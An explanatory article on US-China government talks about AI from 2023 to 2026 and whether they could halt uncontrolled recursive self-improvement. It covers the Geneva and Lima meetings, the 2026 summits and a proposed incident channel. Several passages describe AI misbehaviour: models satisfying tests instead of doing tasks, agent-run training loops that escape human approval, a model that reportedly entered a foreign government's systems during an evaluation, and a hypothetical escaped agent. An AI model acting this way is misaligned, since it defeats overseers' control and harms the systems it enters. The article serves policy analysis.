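# Official US-China talks on AI and whether they could halt uncontrolled recursive self-improvement

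## What are the official talks, and what is the danger they might address?

The United States and China have held official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2024. In September 2026, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to turn the talks into a standing dialogue and to open a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Over the same years, AI systems have taken on a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. Some scientists and legislators fear that this could become a loop that people no longer control, and they want governments to forbid such a loop before anyone starts one. An agreement between the two countries with the strongest AI industries would be the natural first step, and the new dialogue is the natural place to raise it. How realistic such an agreement is depends a good deal on who conducts the talks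 and what exactly the two sides would promise not to do.

### Who talks, and for whom

Diplomats classify talks by whom the participants speak for. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak for their states and can commit them to agreements. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who have no such authority. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them in a private capacity. Because participants in unofficial talks do not speak for their governments, a retired general or a computer scientist can suggest an idea that a minister could not mention without seeming to offer it, and either government can take the idea up later or ignore it.

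Some meetings are hard to assign to a track. On 12 November 2026 Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, spoke at a conference in Beijing attended by representatives of American political parties and business, and by people from Chinese government departments, think tanks and universities. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) does not give the event a track number or suggest that the Americans had a mandate from their government. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, stated an official position outside any negotiation, at a meeting with two private American visitors, John L. Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas L. Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang told them the two countries had a responsibility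 to keep the development of AI under human control.

The American side of the official talks answers to the White House. President Donald Trump settled the September agreement with Xi in person. The Treasury did the groundwork, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel at the preparatory meetings. The State Department, which would ordinarily run a diplomatic dialogue, has had a less visible role, though its diplomats present American positions on AI in other forums. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

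On the Chinese side, Vice Premier He Lifeng's economic team conducts the talks, while the foreign ministry publishes and explains the official record. He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September 2026 for talks on trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) adds in one closing sentence that the teams also discussed AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the May 2025 trade deal shows that the same three people were named as the representatives for that year's tariff negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was also the first under Trump, but officials of the two governments had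 already met on AI in 2024.

The people who negotiate about AI are mostly the people who negotiate about tariffs. They meet often and have direct access to both leaders, but their departments have little experience of testing AI models or judging when one has become dangerous. This is a central concern of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which argues that the two leaders' backing will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what happens next. The paper treats distrust and strategic competition as more fundamental obstacles, but the lack of such agencies does explain how two leaders could sincerely want cooperation and still get very little of it.

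### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a list of outcomes published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The American name is not evidence that the governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the older sense of machines that outthink people.

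Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes what followed. Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, polled followers on several alternatives on 19 September 2026, and three days later told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now say "super intelligence". A State Department official then instructed US diplomats to make the change in all their documents and remarks. An executive order of 29 September extended the change to the whole executive branch, which is to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits.

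The order changes only the label, so any program for sorting a federal agency's mail that counted as AI in August now counts as SI. Existing legal definitions remain in place for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for an intelligence that surpasses human abilities. When Trump announced the change, Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that it was unclear whether he meant to invoke that idea. A scientist who calls for limits on superintelligence and a Treasury official who speaks of managing the risks of SI may therefore be talking about quite different things.

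It is also unclear whether Beijing accepted the new word. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it. But the Chinese foreign ministry's list uses "AI" throughout. The term also appeared in a headline in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) on 29 September, and Wang Yi was still using it in October. Xi may have agreed only to the forum's English name, or the Chinese side may have raised no objection and kept using "AI".

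### The loop

Current AI models consist of very large collections of numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which they repeatedly run examples and exercises through the model and a program adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the answers. Producing a better model than the last one also takes a lot of other work. Developers have to think of a change, such as a new way of grading the model's answers during training, then write the code, try it on a small model and read the results. They discard what failed and use what worked in the next large training run. The finished model then needs testing before anyone relies on it.

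All of it uses compute, the processing power of the chips on which developers train AI, run it and experiment with it. Compute depends on chips that fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, so it cannot be emailed across a border the way an idea for a training method can. US export controls, the rules on which advanced chips and chip-making tools China may buy or use, target compute for this reason.

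Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, happens when AI systems take over this work and use it to build better AI systems. A model writes code, designs experiments, runs them and interprets the results, which helps train a successor that can do the same work better for the model after it. The process only requires each generation to help build the next, not that any model rewrite itself while it runs. If every round also made the following round faster, years of progress might fit into months or less, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. The loop does not guarantee one, because experiments take time and compute however able the experimenter is.

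People use "AI improving AI" for situations that differ enormously in how much say humans keep, and it helps to separate three degrees:

1. AI as a tool. An engineer asks a model for a piece of code, reads it, corrects it and decides what to do with it. The engineer still does the research.
2. AI doing most of the work under supervision. A group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might test two hundred changes to a training method over a weekend and recommend five. People set the goal, examine the recommendation and decide whether the large training run goes ahead. They can stop it halfway.
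3. A loop with no meaningful human approval. The agents choose which changes to pursue, start the training run, judge the new model and hand the next round over to it. People may still receive reports.

Self-improvement is "uncontrolled" when it runs without people able to understand, approve and stop each step that matters. The AI need not be hostile or have escaped. A company could set up such a loop deliberately, on its own premises, because its reviewers had become the slowest part of the process and a competitor was catching up. Formal approval provides little control if AI agents produce more changes in a night than the staff can follow in a month and a manager approves them all the next morning. Supervised research can gradually become uncontrolled in this way, without anyone deciding to give up control.

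One danger is that flaws could build up while nobody is able to check for them. If a model has a flaw in its aims that its developers have missed, such as a tendency to satisfy the test instead of doing the task, and it designs the training and tests for its successor, the flaw may pass down. Each generation will also be harder for people to examine than the one before. A second danger concerns governments in particular. A state that believed its rival had started such a loop would have to guess how far ahead the rival might be in six months, and it would be likely to guess badly if it were frightened.

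### What a red line would be

Proposals to prevent this usually take the form of a red line, a stated limit on what AI may do, or on what people may build it to do, which the parties promise not to cross. To be useful, a red line has to name an act. At the White House in September, Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In November, Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. These very similar statements are principles. Someone drafting an agreement could start from either, but an engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco couldn't tell from them which experiment to cancel. An example of a red line, though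 perhaps not a good one, is "No AI system may start the training of its successor without the approval of a named person".

A treaty, by contrast, is a legal form, binding under international law on the states that join it. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which is one reason presidents often prefer less formal agreements. A joint statement, for example, is a text that both governments put their names to. Breaking it is politically embarrassing, but it ordinarily creates no legal duty. Two governments could put the same red line into a treaty or a joint statement. The September outcome was presented more loosely still, with each government issuing its own account in its own vocabulary.

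In a slowdown, unlike a red line, the parties agree to develop AI more slowly without banning any particular act. They might train large models less often or use less compute, for instance. This would delay useful and dangerous work alike. A red line on uncontrolled self-improvement would let supervised research continue as fast as its supervisors could manage, although in practice waiting for them might slow it considerably.

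Nuclear testing offers an example of each. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused test explosions in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause depended on all three being willing to continue it, and it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which drew a clear line by prohibiting nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground. Both superpowers went on developing nuclear weapons within those limits. AI development could likewise continue if uncontrolled self-improvement were halted.

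The two governments could discuss recursive self-improvement at their next meeting without coming much closer to halting it. For the subject to come up, at least one government would have to see it as a danger, an official would have to be willing to raise it, and the other side would have to agree to discuss some version of it. Halting it would require a limit precise enough to follow, authority over the companies and laboratories that do the work, and some reason for each government to believe that the other was keeping its word.

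## What did the two governments discuss between 2023 and 2025?

President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They mostly discussed other matters, including the fentanyl trade and contacts between their armed forces. On AI, they agreed only that their governments should talk. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, about the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), names no topic for the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged the agreement modest and noted that its form and substance were still unclear.

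Washington had wanted something more specific. The Deccan Herald reported that in June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had suggested requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons". Shortly before Woodside, news stories predicted that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders. They made no such pledge. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis of why the attempt failed, recounts that Biden's aides promised only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi. From then on, the two governments seem to have handled the nuclear question separately from the AI talks, and they made more progress on it.

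### One meeting in Geneva

Wang Yi and the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first session, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. The two governments had described its purpose differently. American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and did not expect "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research on advanced AI and bargaining over export controls. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one official told Martina and Hunnicutt (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), consisted of AI's technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective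 concern", which for Beijing included export controls.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls, joined them. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included people from the science and industry ministries, the state economic planner, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Asia Society notes that neither government put its arms control specialists in charge, and that the technical expertise needed to discuss advanced models was "sorely lacking".

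Each side published its own summary the next day. Watson (2024), the spokesperson for the National Security Council, called the discussion "candid and constructive". Watson said the Americans stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Watson did not specify the misuse, but a speech five months later probably shows what the Americans meant. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) accused China of using AI to repress its own population, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies.

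The Chinese summary has a different emphasis. In Geopolitechs' translation, the Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to play "a leading role" in governing AI and objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure". The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "restrictions and repression" instead. An Associated Press report in Newsday observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. The two summaries overlap very little. Both governments said that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and that they should carry out their presidents' agreement at Woodside to hold talks.

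Opinions differ on how badly the Geneva meeting went. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who once worked on Xi's visits for the US government, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different expectations of the agenda and results. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that Geneva produced no significant results but maintained that the delegations identified critical areas of risk for further work. Sullivan had been responsible for the policy and had some reason to judge it favourably. The published summaries fit Hass's description better, although few deliverables could be expected from a first meeting when its American organisers had ruled them out in advance.

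### The second round that never came

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test of the talks would be whether they continued. In late August 2024, Sullivan spent two days with Wang Yi in Beijing. *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Foreign Ministry, lists a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time" among the results. At a press conference the next day, Sullivan (2024) spoke of "work towards another round". Neither gave a date, and the second round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

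Neither government appears to have explained this publicly. The American election was probably part of the reason. It was ten weeks away when Wang and Sullivan met, and Chinese officials had little reason to begin something that the next president might drop. Other disputes between the two countries could also interfere. heise's *USA and China* reported that in July 2024 Beijing cancelled a meeting on nuclear arms control in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan. Nothing had changed on technology restrictions either, the subject China most wanted to raise, so a second round would have repeated the same grievances from both sides. Sullivan told reporters in Beijing that the two sides had had a "vigorous give-and-take" about the restrictions, without agreement on some of it.

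### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments found it easier to support each other at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution on AI, a US draft on safe, secure and trustworthy systems for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

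Biden and Xi both counted this exchange as an achievement when they met later in the year. It showed that each government would back the other's resolution on AI during a bitter dispute over chips. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and both texts deal only with civilian uses of AI. Most governments want AI to be safe and poorer countries to share in it, so neither the United States nor China had to give anything up by signing the other's resolution.

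### Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses almost identical wording. Sullivan has since called this a joint statement, but the leaders did not issue a common document. Each government put the sentence in its own readout, in a paragraph about AI, though the sentence itself does not mention AI.

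The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Chinese readout put the nuclear line at the very end of its main text and suggested that this reflected China's reluctance. The readout also omits an agreement that the Americans reported, to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". But about three and a half hours later, China's Foreign Ministry published a second account with a fuller passage on AI, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It includes both the nuclear line and the one on military AI, so Beijing was evidently willing to be associated with them, if not to give them prominence.

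The Lima commitment is narrower than two earlier texts. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Informing that decision includes detecting a possible missile launch with early-warning systems, judging whether it is real, and putting together the options. If AI did all of this and gave the president a recommendation with six minutes to act on it, a human would still control the decision in the sense of the Lima sentence. The 2022 promise would rule that out, at least for the critical steps. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, governments called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign that text, though it accepted the narrower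 Lima wording two months later.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover conventional weapons. The line about prudence does, but it does not specify any weapon or practice to avoid. The two governments also set up no way for either to verify that the other was keeping its word, and it is hard to see how this promise could be verified. Even an inspector admitted to a command post might see an officer at a desk without learning whether the officer ever questioned the software's recommendations.

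In a briefing after the meeting, Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, told reporters that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere". He thought the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in the field. Paul Scharre, a military AI expert at the Center for a New American Security, had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in May, as quoted by Keaten (2024) in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*.

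### Why a simple sentence took more than a year

Sullivan says it still took over a year of negotiation to clear that bar. One reason he gives is that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, whatever their content. Another is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so if China accepted it bilaterally, the difference between Beijing and Moscow would be public.

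Lawfare's analysis, written after the failure at Woodside, adds a less obvious explanation. The United States had already committed to human control, so it would concede nothing new in a bilateral pledge. Although this should have made agreement easier, it may have made the offer look worthless or suspicious. Psychologists describe a similar effect, reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal merely because an adversary made it. The analysis also notes that other countries had doubts. The Americans put a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it in November because the sentence had become an obstacle for some of the states they wanted to sign.

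It isn't clear what changed Beijing's mind. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether the Chinese position had moved, he replied that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and now they did. The Geneva session probably had little to do with it, since Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, wrote that the delegations there were not thought to have discussed nuclear decisions. The narrower wording may have helped. Xi may also have seen some value in leaving the next administration a small agreement, though that is a guess.

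### What the unofficial talks contributed

Scholars and former officials had been discussing these questions for years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019, with Hass and the technology scholar R. David Edelman among the Americans and Xiao Qian among the Chinese. Edelman, who has also worked in the White House, says serving officials do not have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each element of a problem. He says outsiders do, and can use that time to look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Hass adds that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one makes a lot of progress.

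The evidence does not quite show that this dialogue led directly to the Lima sentence. Hass and Edelman do not claim the credit, and Sullivan's account of the negotiation is about governments. But the dialogue could make the subject familiar. By 2024 both capitals had people who had already argued about AI and nuclear weapons with the other side and knew which words caused trouble.

Participants in a separate series of unofficial (Track 2) talks met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports one participant's view that AI would probably not have been on the list of results at Woodside without Track 2 work, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. The participant was anonymous and had an interest in crediting Track 2, but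 the explanation is plausible, since the American participants met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

This second group also found that turning a principle into a usable rule takes a lot of work. Its members spent a long time misunderstanding each other about autonomous weapons, until both sides wrote down their definitions. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon struck another country's aircraft and killed the pilot because of a fault in the weapon's algorithm. Nobody thought the victim's government would believe it was an accident. According to the American account, this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond broad principles. The group went on to draft standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents involving it, including how a country might show that it had found the cause and would not return the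 weapon to service before fixing it. The official talks had been far less detailed.

### The lapse of 2025

In Lima, a reporter had asked Sullivan whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not," Sullivan answered. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the Geneva channel lapsed. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian (2026) writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the last official AI dialogue was in May 2024 and that two years had passed without another.

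The new administration's views on AI are part of the explanation. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* described a shift towards promoting innovation and away from rules that might slow the industry. It also cited Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris as a sign that Washington might want to abandon multilateral governance. But a government that dislikes global rules can still talk to one rival, as the same administration did with China in 2026. Asia Society puts more weight on the shortage of agencies with technical expertise. Generalist diplomats and White House staff had run the channel, and it did not outlast them or the State Department's envoy post.

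Over the year the two countries moved further apart on who should govern AI. The UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 25 September 2025, little more than a year after the co-sponsored resolutions. At the launch, China's Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" for all countries, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The United States had spoken against such governance at a Security Council debate the day before, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

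Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 to calm a trade war. China had just announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The two presidents agreed to a truce of about a year. According to the Chinese account, Xi mentioned AI in a list of promising areas for cooperation that also included telephone fraud and infectious diseases. No AI talks followed that year, and the presidents agreed to start a new dialogue only when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

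### Did anyone mention losing control?

No public record shows that the two governments discussed self-improving AI or losing control of AI at any official meeting between 2023 and 2025. Neither subject appears in the American or Chinese readouts of the meetings in Woodside, Geneva or Lima.

The readouts are short, and officials may have discussed more than they reported. The American phrase from Woodside, "risks of advanced AI systems", is broad enough to include runaway self-improvement. Before Geneva, an American official expected "a discussion of the full range of risks". Sullivan says the delegations identified critical areas for further work, which could have included loss of control, but does not name them. In the same essay, Sullivan warns of a powerful AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, but describes this as a danger "looking further ahead" and does not attribute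 the warning to the Geneva talks. Neither side would have had an obvious reason to hide a discussion of loss of control, since raising it would accuse nobody, unlike the complaints about misuse and export controls that both published.

The closest the two governments came to limiting self-improving AI was their promise in Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They took more than a year to agree to it, even though it required neither government to stop anything it was doing. A limit on self-improvement would require considerably more, because companies in both countries are already using AI to develop better AI.

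## What did the three summits of 2026 add?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. By the end of November they had revived the official AI talks that lapsed in 2025, and each had promised to warn the other of serious incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on what companies may build. The closest they came to such a limit was an understanding about AI in war, which Bessent described in a television interview.

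### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May was the first by an American president since 2017. While the delegations were still meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they were discussing "guardrails" for the most powerful AI models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models away from "non-state bad actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. This was an easy topic to start with because neither government had to accuse the other of anything.

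Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of that lead. On this view, the United States could never give up its lead in negotiations, because China would then have no reason to keep talking. Opinion in Washington was divided, but not strictly along party lines. Semafor reported that even people who saw some value in a channel with China were wary of trusting it, while others thought a dialogue could backfire.

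Beijing confirmed less. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Guo's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention guardrails, the protocol or non-state actors.

The two governments then took four months to hold a meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they planned talks on the risks of advanced models and the tensions caused by the AI race, to be held before Xi's visit to Washington.

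### From proposal to agreement in five days

Self-improving AI was in the news by then. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, had resigned and accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation with China. Neither government welcomed the idea at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage.

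Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before the presidents did. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent presented it as a matter of openness between the two leading AI powers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was already calling the mechanism an outcome that other countries might copy, although it was still only an American proposal.

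Both governments had agreed to a channel by the end of the week, whereas the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons had taken them more than a year. Officials may have done much of the work before the New York meeting. A channel is also easier to accept than a restriction, particularly if nobody has defined when a government must use it.

### One passage in two vocabularies

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Wang Yi later described the leaders' agreement in much the same way, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent had also talked in May about misuse, which is something people do with AI, so by September the two governments shared at least one worry. Xi's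 remark that AI must stay under human control went further, but it is not in the passage the two governments agreed on.

The American version of that passage is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released shortly before midnight on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list of eight outcomes about seven hours later.

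| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
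| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Each government published its own version, but the two are so close that officials must have worked from a common draft. The one difference in timing may only reflect how the versions were drafted. Read strictly, "by November" would have allowed the United States to hold the meeting in October or count an earlier conversation, while "in November" commits both sides to that month.

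Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, even though the same sentence creates the dialogue. This is probably because China's commerce ministry had already counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers to a "next round", but Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) describes the November talks as the first.

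Neither passage specifies who will lead the delegations, how often they will meet, or whether they may negotiate or only exchange views. Neither contains a limit on developing or using AI. AI is the seventh item in the Chinese list.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) judged that the summit had "more pomp than substance". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who saw an effort to make stability between the countries depend less on their two leaders. This is a fair argument for the dialogue, because the Geneva talks had no fixed successor when Biden left office, whereas a standing forum gives officials a reason to meet again even if the first sessions achieve little.

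The two governments disagreed almost at once about whether the forum should contribute to global rules for AI. On 28 September Guo called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing it. In October Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported. Kratsios, on the American side, had already rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan.

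### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was a teleprinter link, with operators on duty at both ends. In 1971 the two governments agreed that each must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. That rule covered a small number of events, and officers on both sides knew what they would look like.

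The AI channel has no public equivalent of either the operators or the rule yet. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements and found nothing on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either government should do after an alert.

Staffing matters because economic officials negotiated the arrangement. If an AI agent got into a power grid's control system, the grid's operator or an AI company would probably notice first. The news would then have to reach an official who could judge how serious it was and had the authority to tell a rival power. Someone on the other side would also have to be willing to take the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from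 the US defence secretary.

What counts as an incident is harder to settle. Bessent's proposal in New York covered incidents that could affect national security, but the September texts refer to AI or SI incidents without qualification. It is not obvious, for example, whether the new arrangement would require Washington to tell Beijing about a case like one at OpenAI in June 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The damage seems to have been slight and the government affected was Australia's, but Chinese officials would have good reason to want to know that an American model had gone from a test into a foreign government's computers.

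If the reporting threshold is too low, the channel will fill with reports of minor faults that nobody reads. If it is too high, or if each government sets its own, each government can stay silent about the cases that worry the other. A government also has a reason not to report an incident, because the report tells the other side that a company has lost control of a system, and perhaps what that system can do.

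Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have not agreed on when to notify each other of an incident or how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose Beijing warned that an agent from a Chinese laboratory had escaped and was active in the computers of an American port. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether this was an accident or a cover story for espionage. They would want details they could check, such as which accounts the agent was using and how to shut it down, but some of those details could expose how the laboratory's systems work. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

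The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, which the Chinese text mentions after its eight numbered outcomes. It is unclear which line a government would use for an AI incident that looked like a military cyberattack. If it used both, the two messages would have to be consistent.

The channel also suits some dangers much better than others. When an AI agent breaks into a port's computers, there is an event to report and a victim who wants help, but uncontrolled self-improvement might produce neither. If a company chose to let AI agents direct the training of their successors, its staff would see good results quickly, and nobody would have a reason to report a problem until something went wrong. To cover this, the governments would have to agree that starting such a loop is itself a reportable incident. They have not announced such an agreement.

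### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, eight days before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen. Much of the speech was about trade. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple". He presented the AI dialogue, along with new boards on trade and investment, as one of the channels that would help the two countries manage their rivalry.

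On AI, Bessent told the audience that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He repeated the promise of a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI under human control.

The four announced subjects are AI's risks and benefits, incident alerts, testing before release, and human judgment. The first two are in both governments' September texts. Bessent announced the other two for the American side, and China's public summary does not list them. China may well be willing to discuss them, since Xi has spoken of human control. But Bessent used the word "expect", so it is unclear whether Chinese negotiators had agreed to the agenda or he was describing what Washington wanted on it.

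Testing is the most practical of the four. Specialists could compare how they check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, for example, without handing over the model. Testing before release would do less about self-improvement, because a company can use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before offering it to customers. By then, the model might already have helped to build its successor. A test meant to catch this would have to happen before the company used the model in its own research.

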